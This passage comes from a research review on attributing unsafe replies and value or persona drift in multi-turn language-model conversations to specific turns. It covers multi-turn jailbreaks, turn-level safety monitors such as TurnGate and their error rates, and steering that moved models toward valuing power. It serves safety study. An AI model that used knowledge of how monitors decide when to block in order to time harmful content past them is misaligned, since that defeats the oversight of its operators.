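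This experiment measures the joint effect of words that can come from several messages. It therefore avoids the problem of interchangeable messages, but it doesn't show how much each message contributed. A success shows that the highlighted text as a whole helped to produce the unsafe reply.

Choosing the right messages seems to matter more than choosing the right words within them. Deleting the highest-scoring words changed the probe's classification from unsafe to safe in 48.4% of the held-out unsafe conversations, compared with 44.0% for deleting random stretches of the same messages and 2.2% for deleting words only from the user's last message. These figures describe the probe's classifications, and the model that wrote the unsafe reply might respond differently to the same deletions.

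The probe's highlights are better treated as suggestions than as findings. It marked at least one message in 42.2% of 587 harmless conversations designed to resemble unsafe ones. Its score for identifying the right messages, which penalizes both missed and wrongly marked messages, fell from 61.9 to 46.9 when the researchers paraphrased the user's messages. The paraphrases were meant to preserve the meaning, so a reliable attribution should have changed little.

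### Leave-one-turn-out and human judgments

Before seeing the probe's highlights, the two human readers also marked the user messages they considered essential to the unsafe outcome. Subramanian and colleagues then checked whether each method's selection included at least one message that each reader had marked. Every method selected the same number of messages in a given conversation. Among the 117 conversations that both readers considered unsafe, the probe's selection met this criterion in 99.1%, that of a method called leave-one-turn-out in 70.9%, and random selection in 34.8%.

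The baseline masks each user message in turn and records how much the unsafe probability falls according to the probe's own classifier. The model that wrote the unsafe reply never responds to the edited conversation. The 70.9% therefore shows that changes in a classifier's unsafe probability are a mediocre guide to the messages people consider essential. It provides almost no evidence about leave-one-out effects measured by removing a message and replaying the conversation.

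If anything, the comparison favors replay. The probe was trained to predict which messages matter using experiments that replaced one message or passage at a time and let the original model respond. Its agreement with the readers suggests that those experiments usually identify messages that people also find important. But the readers judged importance by reading, so they could agree that a message was essential even if removing it would change nothing.

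The researchers also asked language models to name the responsible messages. Where the dataset had no annotated evidence, the model that had been under attack still named at least one message 99.3% of the time, and a separate safety judge did so 94.7% of the time, compared with 28.7% for the probe. These false positives were the safety judge's main weakness, since when there was evidence to find, its first choice was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 85.0% for the probe.

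### Blocking a reply before the later turns exist

A monitor on a live service has to decide before the user receives a reply or sends another message. It can't calculate leave-one-out effects or Shapley values for the final outcome, because both require the complete conversation. It needs a chronological measure, which depends only on the conversation so far.

Shen and colleagues built a monitor of this kind called TurnGate. At each turn, a model with 4 billion parameters reads the history, the user's new message and the reply that the chat model proposes to send, then passes or blocks the reply. The proposed reply is important because the same question could receive general guidance or the missing details of a harmful plan. The turn that TurnGate should block is

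t* = the smallest t for which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1,

where xₜ is everything the monitor reads at turn t, g is the harmful objective, and Suff is 1 if the information is enough to achieve g and 0 otherwise. If the information is never enough, t* is infinite and the monitor should block nothing.

If we use sufficiency as the outcome score, the score is 0 until the turn that completes the information needed for the harmful objective, and 1 from then on. The prefix difference is therefore 1 at that turn and 0 at every other. If the objective requires two facts, the reply that supplies the second gets all the credit. This is fine for a monitor, because blocking that reply prevents the harm. But it is a weaker way to assign blame because, as usual with chronological accounting, the credit depends on which fact came first.

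The answer also depends on what the user already knows. Someone who knew one of the two facts beforehand would have enough information as soon as the model supplied the other. Shen and colleagues recognize that the labels vary with the user's prior knowledge and the choice of judge model, and describe them as empirical estimates.

The dataset covers chemistry and cybersecurity, with 20 conversations for each of 400 harmful and 400 harmless objectives, or 8,000 conversations of each kind. An automated attacker explored different lines of questioning while a judge model checked whether the harmful objective was within reach. A second model then confirmed that the information was sufficient at the labeled turn but not one turn earlier. The harmful conversations end at the labeled turn, so they provide no evidence about later replies. They also can't show whether removing an earlier message would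 have prevented the harm, since an attacker might have found another route.

On held-out conversations, the researchers compared TurnGate with the same underlying model trained on one label per conversation, and with GPT-5.2 reading only the user's messages:

| Monitor | Blocked at the right turn | Blocked too early | Missed | Harmless conversations left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 83.4% |
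| Trained on whole-conversation labels | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 64.8% |

TurnGate stopped 82% of the harmful conversations in time, about half of them at exactly the right turn. A model trained on whole conversations caught more of the harmful ones but also interrupted nearly two in five harmless ones. Labels for individual turns helped, but identifying the exact turn remained difficult.

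Whether blocking early is an error depends on the definition. Yan and colleagues count it as a success. They measure how many turns before the first unsafe reply a monitor raises the alarm, and their own monitor was 1.06 to 1.20 turns early on average in three sets of conversations. Five classifiers that judged each turn separately were late on average in all three. Suppose the reply at turn 4 is both the first unsafe reply and the one that completes the information. Yan and colleagues would count an alarm at turn 3 as one turn of useful warning, while Shen and colleagues would count it as a premature block.

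The turn that triggers an alarm also need not be the most influential one. Yan and colleagues' monitor adds up evidence from each turn until the total crosses a threshold. If three messages each add 2 units and the threshold is 5, the alarm sounds at the third, although all three contributed equally to the total. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its defense needed turn 2 or later to detect over 70% of multi-turn attacks. This is good evidence that the first message often isn't enough to recognize an attack, but it doesn't show that the later messages had more effect on the model.

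### A feature graph of a 14-turn conversation

Researchers can also look for influential turns by examining the model's internal activity. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that translate this activity into a short list of features, many of which people can interpret. A standard sparse autoencoder produces a separate list for every token, so a long conversation yields far too many features to examine. Der and colleagues instead average the activity over each turn, then describe that turn with about 128 features at each layer they study.

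An attribution graph connects the model's internal features. The strength of each link is an estimate of how much a small change in one feature would change another feature in a later layer, in the same turn or a later turn. An investigator can start from a feature of the final reply and follow the strongest links back to earlier turns.

Der and colleagues' main example is a 14-turn conversation from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of recorded chats, in which a model went from refusing to complying and finally produced degenerate, repetitive text. They built the graph by running the transcript through Qwen2.5 7B, which was not the model in the conversation. Software reduced the full graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million links to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 links. The researchers then selected a small part by hand, starting from the repetitive text and grouping features with similar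 meanings. In this part, features for AI safety disclaimers, nuclear weapons and domination in earlier turns link to a feature for jailbreak attempts, which links to a feature for repetitive text. With standard features, the links led instead to chemical compound names and JSON, a data format, which made little sense as an explanation.

The graph traces the repetitive text at the end, so even if every link is correct, it doesn't identify the turn that led the model to stop refusing. It also describes how Qwen2.5 7B processes the transcript, which may differ from how the original model wrote its replies.

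Der and colleagues tested whether links of this kind predict what happens when someone changes a feature. In 300 other conversations, they adjusted the source features of the 40 strongest links in each graph. The target feature almost always moved in the predicted direction. The predicted sizes of the changes were less accurate with turn-averaged features than with the alternatives, and accuracy fell in longer conversations. The tests covered conversations with two, four and six turns, so the 14-turn case is well outside that range. The tests also measured changes in other features, which can occur without altering the text.

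Another of their experiments suggests that the graphs can shift attribution in the right direction but only weakly single out the relevant text. The researchers wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs of instructions and asked eight questions, each relevant to one paragraph. The relevant paragraph's share of the attribution always rose compared with a neutral question, but by at most 1.8 percentage points. For a multiplication problem, the math paragraph's share rose from 6.2% to 7.0%.

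Interactions between turns also make attribution harder. Each link estimates the effect of a small change while everything else stays fixed, so, like a leave-one-out effect, it can be close to zero for each of two turns that can replace each other. Subramanian and colleagues similarly warn that methods that use gradients, as this one does, can disagree with the results of actual deletions when an effect is spread over a passage or has leveled off.

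Selecting the graph by hand makes a single case even weaker evidence, because researchers are more likely to keep a path that makes sense to them. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that different attribution algorithms can select different parts of the same model for the same task. It therefore repeats its traces with a second algorithm and with reworded instructions. A similar check would be to have two people trace the 14-turn conversation without seeing each other's choices.

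*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which an attribution is faithful only if its scores predict the effects of interventions, and only if training has prepared the model for the altered states those interventions create. To test the first condition, an investigator could suppress the feature for jailbreak attempts and check whether the repetitive text becomes less likely, then suppress an equally active feature from outside the graph as a control. She would also need to replace the earlier messages the graph points to and replay the conversation, since a feature that appears in a turn may not depend on that turn's message. Without such results, the graph is a reasonable guide to which turns to test first, but it doesn't establish that any of them caused the behavior.

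## Tracing value drift to particular turns

An investigator can measure value drift after every turn, whereas an unsafe reply is a single event. She asks the model the same test questions each time and plots the scores as a curve. If d₀ is the score before the conversation and dₙ is the score after turn n, the changes d₁ − d₀, d₂ − d₁ and so on are prefix differences, and they add up to the total change, dₙ − d₀.

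*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a shift in belief as the change in a model's answers to a fixed question between an empty and a full context. It treats the model's stated beliefs and its behavior, such as which tool it calls, as separate outcomes. Asking the questions can influence the later conversation, so it is safer to ask them in a copy of the conversation and then discard it. The wording of the questions can also affect the answers. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), which simulated doctors discussing a patient, changing one word of a test question overrode a pediatrician's cautious persona.

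Scoring every turn can reveal a reversal that comparing only the first and last scores would miss. *Model vs. User* (2026) tested four methods of steering the values a model expresses. In one condition, all four moved the model toward valuing power for the first three or four turns. With one of the methods, the trend then reversed, and by turn 7 the model again favored universalism, as it did without steering.

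### Why the largest step may not be the cause

Suppose a user asks a model to talk like an old friend (message A), makes small talk (B), and then asks whether it minds being switched off (C). The drift score runs from 0 to 1:

| Version | Start | After A | After B | After C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| A blanked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

C has by far the largest step, 0.60. But blanking A lowers the final score by 0.55, eleven times A's own step. A made the model responsive to C, which becomes visible only when C arrives. The curve would look the same if C had its full effect without A, so we can't distinguish the two situations from the curve alone.

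An experiment in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) shows this kind of preparation. In the first turn, the researchers told a model to play one of 275 roles and asked it one of ten unrelated questions. In the second, they asked a harmful question. They used the same 440 harmful questions after each of the 2,750 openings, so differences in the rate of harmful answers came from the openings. A model playing a demon gave more harmful answers than one playing an angel. The first turn therefore determined much of how likely the model was to answer harmfully in the second, where all the harmful answers appeared.

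### Values, persona and performance

Researchers use the word "drift" for changes in what a model says it values, in the character it presents, and in how well it performs a task. A turn can change one of these without changing the others.

Studies of expressed values have found less runaway change than the term "value drift" suggests. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) prompted a model in the first turn to express a value such as benevolence more or less strongly than usual, then asked it 100 questionnaire items in random order. Over the 100 turns, the model's answers drifted back toward neutral whether the prompt had strengthened or weakened the value. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated societies of personas with assigned values and compared each persona's position in its first two conversations with its position over all of them. On the stricter of two measures, 1.9% of personas shifted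 with GPT-4o and 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B.

That comparison probably understates the change, because the full history includes the first two conversations. Many personas may also have departed from their assigned values before the first measurement, in which case a drift curve can't be used to attribute that change to particular turns. The share of personas with moderate positions on both of the study's dimensions was 19.8% when the researchers set up the simulation, but between 6.6% and 13.0% when they evaluated the conversations.

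Performance can fall much more sharply. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that three models' accuracy fell from about 0.6 in turns 1 to 5 to about 0.1 after turn 20. Harder questions don't explain the drop. In dialogues where the difficulty never increased, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 0.10 to 0.14 with the full history and 0.82 to 0.86 with a verified summary of the current state. This comparison points to the accumulated history in general, not to particular turns. The drop is also no evidence about values, since a model can lose track of a problem without its values changing.

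### Messages that move a model from its default persona

Lu and colleagues measured persona in the internal activity of three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They recorded each model's average activity while it played roles such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and again while it behaved as its default persona. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average activity across roles to the average activity of the default persona. Projecting a reply's activity onto this axis measures how closely the model resembles its default persona in that reply.

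The researchers then had other language models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long. The models being tested stayed close to their default persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The results are averages over many conversations, so they show which subjects lead to drift and roughly when, but they don't identify a particular message.

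Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into vectors representing their meaning and used the vectors to predict the model's position in its next reply. The vectors explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and edits were associated with the default persona, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own processes were associated with departures from it. But the vectors explained only 10% of the variation in the change in position from the previous reply, which is the step on the drift curve.

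The two results are consistent if the model's position mostly follows the latest message. Suppose the latest message fully determined the position. The step would still depend on the previous message too, so the position implied by the latest message would explain only (1 − ρ)/2 of the variation in steps, where ρ is the correlation between consecutive positions. If ρ is 0.8, that is 10%. Messages could therefore have a strong effect despite the low figure. The figure suggests that steps are a poor way to find influential messages, because each step also depends on the model's position after the previous message.

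This regression comes closer than the other drift studies here to identifying the responsible turns, but it shows only a correlation. Lu and colleagues point out that the user's message depends on the conversation so far. A user may disclose something painful at turn 10 because the model's reply at turn 9 prompted it, and the regression would attribute the resulting position entirely to the disclosure. Sending the same disclosure after different histories would separate its effect from that of the earlier turns.

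One case study shows an early message losing its influence. The first message told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and its position started far from the default. Questions about the character's background moved it further away, while ordinary requests for explanations brought it back. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but after these explanations, it refused in half the runs to help obtain a fake passport. The explanations probably contributed to the refusals, but the passport question was new, so part of the difference could come from the question itself.

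Lu and colleagues also replayed conversations with the same user messages while keeping the model's position on the axis from falling below its typical value, which made the replies much safer. In a separate test on 1,100 jailbreak prompts, the rate of harmful responses fell by nearly 60% with no loss on standard benchmarks. This is good evidence that whatever the axis measures contributes to the behavior. It can't show which turn mattered, because the researchers applied the limit throughout each conversation. It would be useful to test the limit on one reply at a time.

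### Drift during a long coding session

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured persona through the wording of a model's answers. They took a real session in which a programmer worked with a coding agent for 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. They copied it at 12 points and at each one asked 23 models questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3 on how much they sounded like a standard assistant, which would typically disclaim having preferences. The drift gap is the score after meaningless filler of the same length and structure minus the score after the real session.

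The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. It was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but −0.05 for Claude Opus 4.1, so models from the same developer can behave very differently. In a September 2026 extension to newer models, the gap was 1.20 for Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

To see when drift begins, the researchers tested four Claude models at closer intervals early in the session:

| Agent steps completed | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
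|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

When drift begins depends on both the model and the text. All four models were given the same transcript, but Sonnet 4.5 had already drifted after one step and Opus 4.1 never did. An investigator looking only at Sonnet 4.6 might search steps 6 to 25 for the message that changed it, without seeing that the onset differs between models. For the first three models, the 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.4 or more on either side, so small differences between rows mean little.

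Another test provides evidence against any single turn being responsible. Ding and colleagues collected 57 sessions and replaced the real history with either a shuffled version or text from an unrelated session. Both replacements shifted the persona about as much as the original did, with differences of 0.018 and 0.013 that were indistinguishable from zero. If one message had been decisive, substituting an unrelated session should have removed its effect. Exposure to real agent work in general seems to be enough to shift the persona.

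Coding agents periodically compact their history, replacing older material with a summary so that the session can continue. This did not meaningfully change the gap, although we might expect it to remove the cause of the drift. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by −0.03 on average (95% confidence interval −0.074 to 0.019), and the researchers had decided in advance to treat anything within 0.08 of zero as no meaningful change. The summary may preserve whatever causes the drift, or new work may bring the drift back quickly. The second explanation is plausible because the drift began early in three of the four Claude models.

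The evidence that drift doesn't accumulate is weaker than the number of sessions suggests. Most of the measurements gave the model only a fixed-length portion of the session, so older turns could not affect the results. A check with the full history found a change of 0.01 between the start and end of the session, but its confidence interval ran from −0.17 to 0.18.

The size of the drift also depends on which model scores it. Over the 57 sessions, the main judge model gave an average gap of 0.165, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166. The judges agreed much more closely on which models drifted most. The wording-based score also doesn't always follow the Assistant Axis. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B's internal activity back toward the default persona, its position on the axis recovered but the judge's score fell by 0.24. A turn could therefore appear responsible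 for drift on one persona curve but not on the other. The drift measured here also includes behavior such as naming a favorite programming language, which is far from a change in values.

### Conversations that settle into an end state

Some drift may depend more on which models are talking than on the content of any particular turn. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, and represented each reply as a vector. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations ended in a region of that vector space characteristic of the model. This also happened without instructions to argue for or against, and when they repeated some of the debates with different random seeds.

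When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each talked to itself. The two models often moved by different amounts. On a scale where 0 means a model ends where it would have ended alone and 1 means it ends where its partner usually does, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. These figures describe the style and content of replies. Ko and Geiping also measured each model's expressed opinions with a questionnaire after every turn, and found no common pattern. Some models moved toward neutral, GPT models assigned to oppose a statement sometimes became more supportive of it, and Grok kept a strong position throughout.

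The study describes end states, so it doesn't identify which turn caused the drift or when the drift began. But it suggests why a search for the responsible turn could fail. If many different conversations lead to the same end state, removing any one turn may change very little even when the total drift is large, as with interchangeable turns in a jailbreak. Swapping one of the participants would be more informative than removing a turn.

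*Drift No More?* (2025) also finds that drift levels off. At each turn t, it compares the test model's probabilities for possible replies, qₜ, with those of a reference model that reads the same history, pₜ. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

Dₜ = Σ qₜ(y) log [qₜ(y) / pₜ(y)],

which is zero when the two models agree completely. It did not grow without limit as conversations continued.

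Steps become misleading when a model tends to return to its usual state. Suppose that at each turn half of the existing drift disappears and the new message adds its own push. The first message pushes by 4 and the next two add nothing. The curve then goes from 0 to 4, 2 and 1, and the steps are +4, −2 and −1. The second and third messages appear to have undone three quarters of the drift, although it would have faded the same way after any other neutral messages. Blanking the first message would correctly show that it accounts for the 1 that remains. The fading values in *VALUEFLOW* may be an example. *VALUEFLOW* randomized the question order and repeated the sequence 50 times for each setting, so particular questions are unlikely to have caused the decline.

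### Reminders given at different times

If a particular moment caused most of the drift, a well-timed correction should help more than one on a fixed schedule. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. They instructed four models to play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Drift here means losing an assigned persona, whereas Lu and colleagues studied departures from the default one. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a standard scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

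Some conversations received reminders on a fixed schedule, after turns 8, 16 and 24. In others, the software sent a reminder whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. The content also varied:

| Reminder | Timing | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember your persona" message | Fixed | 22% |
| "Remember your persona" message | When drift appeared | 27% |
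| Full persona description | Fixed | 35% |
| Full persona description | When drift appeared | 38% |
| Instructions written for the behavior that had changed | When drift appeared | 87% |

The overall difference between fixed and triggered timing was not statistically significant, even though the triggered versions usually sent more reminders (a median of four or five, compared with three). The reminder's content mattered much more. Leins and colleagues suggest that triggered reminders come too late because drift must already be large enough to detect. The timing result also fits a steady loss of the persona better than a sudden one, but this evidence is only indirect because a different trigger might have worked better.

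The study doesn't identify a turn that caused the drift, and the trigger marks only when the drift's effect became large. The study does show the effect of the messages the researchers added. On the fixed schedule, the score fell by an average of 4.77 points between ratings that had no short reminder between them, and by 0.55 points when there was one. This difference somewhat overstates the reminders' effect, because the intervals without reminders include the initial decline in the score. The software deleted each reminder after the next reply, so any lasting benefit must have come through that reply and what followed from it.

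A reminder that reduces drift is weak evidence of what caused the drift. Ding and colleagues found that a short exchange restating that the model was an AI assistant without preferences raised its score from 1.54 to 2.91. Exchanges of the same form about unrelated matters, such as converting units, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16. Part of the recovery therefore came from the structured interruption, regardless of its content.

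### Adding up small credits along a path

Measuring a drift curve in smaller steps might seem to solve the attribution problem, since interactions almost vanish when each change is tiny. Economists have studied this case using an index, proposed by François Divisia in the 1920s, that continuously divides growth in spending between prices and quantities. Oulton (2022), in *The Divisia approach to measuring output and productivity*, considers it the ideal that practical indices should approximate.

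Spending is the sum of each good's price times its quantity. At any instant, the growth rate of spending splits exactly into two parts:

growth of spending = Σ wᵢ × (growth of price i) + Σ wᵢ × (growth of quantity i),

where wᵢ is the share of spending that goes to good i. The Divisia price index adds up the first part over the whole period:

ln P = ∫ Σ wᵢ(t) × (growth of price i at time t) dt.

There is no interaction left to assign, but the shares that weight each small price change vary along the way. Two economies can start with the same prices and quantities, end with the same prices and quantities, and still have different price indices because they took different routes. Oulton notes, however, that the route makes no difference if people's choices follow stable preferences under which they would buy goods in the same proportions at any income.

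An analyst who compares only the start and end of a conversation still implicitly chooses how to divide the change. Similarly, Balk (2005) finds in *Divisia price and quantity indices* that every index comparing only two dates is equivalent to adding up small changes along some particular curve between them.

Statistical agencies run into a version of this when they chain many monthly price comparisons together. *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, a study from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes a check called the unity test, in which the analyst adds an artificial final month with the same prices and quantities as the first. The chained index should return to 1, and any other result is chain drift. Suppose two goods have equal shares of spending and their prices alternate, one costing $1 while the other costs $2. Each month, one price doubles and the other halves,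 so the average price ratio is ½ × (2 + ½) = 1.25. The index rises by 25% a month, even though prices return to their starting values every second month.

The Bureau's formula for its chained index does far better than this simple average. The study estimates that chain drift adds 0.11% to the measured price change. A monthly chained index using the older Laspeyres formula, which weights price changes by the earlier month's purchases, drifts substantially.

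The same thing can happen with a drift curve. Let the drift score equal x times y, where x is how emotional the user's messages are and y is how intimate a character the model has adopted. Both start at 1, rise to 2 and return to 1:

| Turn | x | y | Drift score | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| User becomes more emotional | 2 | 1 | 2 | +1 to x |
| Model becomes more intimate | 2 | 2 | 4 | +2 to y |
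| User calms down | 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 to x |
| Model returns to its usual manner | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 to y |

The credits sum to +1 − 2 = −1 for x and +2 − 1 = +1 for y. An analyst who adds up the steps by speaker would report that the model increased the drift by 1 and the user reduced it by 1, although both are back where they began and there is no drift. After ten such cycles, the figures would be +10 and −10. If the model had moved first each time, the signs would be reversed.

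Splitting each turn into a thousand small changes doesn't reduce the error, because only one factor moves at a time and the credits stay the same. The size of the error equals the area that the path encloses when we plot x against y, which here is a square of area 1. If x and y had risen together and then returned along the same line, the path would have enclosed no area and both credits would have been zero.

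Divisia's method uses growth rates, so it would avoid the error in this example. On a log scale, x gains ln 2 and later loses ln 2, and so does y. This works because the log of a product is the sum of the logs. If the drift score were xy + 1 instead, the log credits around the same loop would be −0.105 for x and +0.105 for y.

Divisia wanted his index to depend on the path prices took, because the events along the way are part of what happened to them. This is reasonable for conversations too. An investigator can learn something about how the drift score reached 4 from the steps that led there, but she can't use their sum to divide responsibility for the model's final state.

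### The same turns in a different order

The most direct way to distinguish accumulated influence from a decisive turn is to send the same messages in different chronological orders and finish with the same test. Unlike changing the accounting order, this produces a new conversation each time, with new replies from the model.

*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) offers a template for the design, although it measures task performance rather than values. It gave language models the evidence in medical cases piece by piece, then rearranged the evidence before a chosen point in up to four ways per case and kept everything afterward the same. Between 29.0% and 52.9% of the final diagnoses changed. Some models assigned nearly the same probabilities to the possible diagnoses at the chosen point under different orderings, but later reached different conclusions. A turn-by-turn curve can therefore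 look almost identical in two conversations that are about to diverge.

*Ask WhAI* varied the order in which its simulated pediatrician met specialists. The pediatrician came to believe in a disputed diagnosis only after hearing from a rheumatologist, and an earlier conversation with a neurologist strengthened the effect. The earlier turn seems to have made the model more responsive to the later one, but each result is an average of only three runs.

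For value drift, the investigator could write four user messages that make sense in any order, and copy the conversation after each one to ask the test questions. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Final score in different orders | Where the curve moves most | Effect of blanking a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence accumulates | About the same | No particular message | Small for every message |
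| One message is decisive | About the same | At that message, wherever it comes | Large for that message only |
| One message prepares the model for another | Higher when the preparation comes first | At the second of the pair | Large for both |
| Only the latest message matters | Depends on which comes last | Wherever the type of message changes | Large only for the last message |

The final score alone would not distinguish the first two explanations, so the investigator also needs the curve or the blanked versions. Each order should be repeated many times to see how much the score varies by chance. Four messages have 24 orders, so running each order 50 times would take 1,200 conversations, as many as Leins and colleagues ran.

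Existing results support different explanations. The shuffled coding sessions fit accumulation, or perhaps mere exposure, better than a single decisive message. The regression by Lu and colleagues fits the last row, where a rising curve would mostly reflect what the user had just said. But *Old Habits Die Hard* finds that a model's behavior two and three turns back still somewhat influences what it does next, so the latest message probably isn't the whole explanation.
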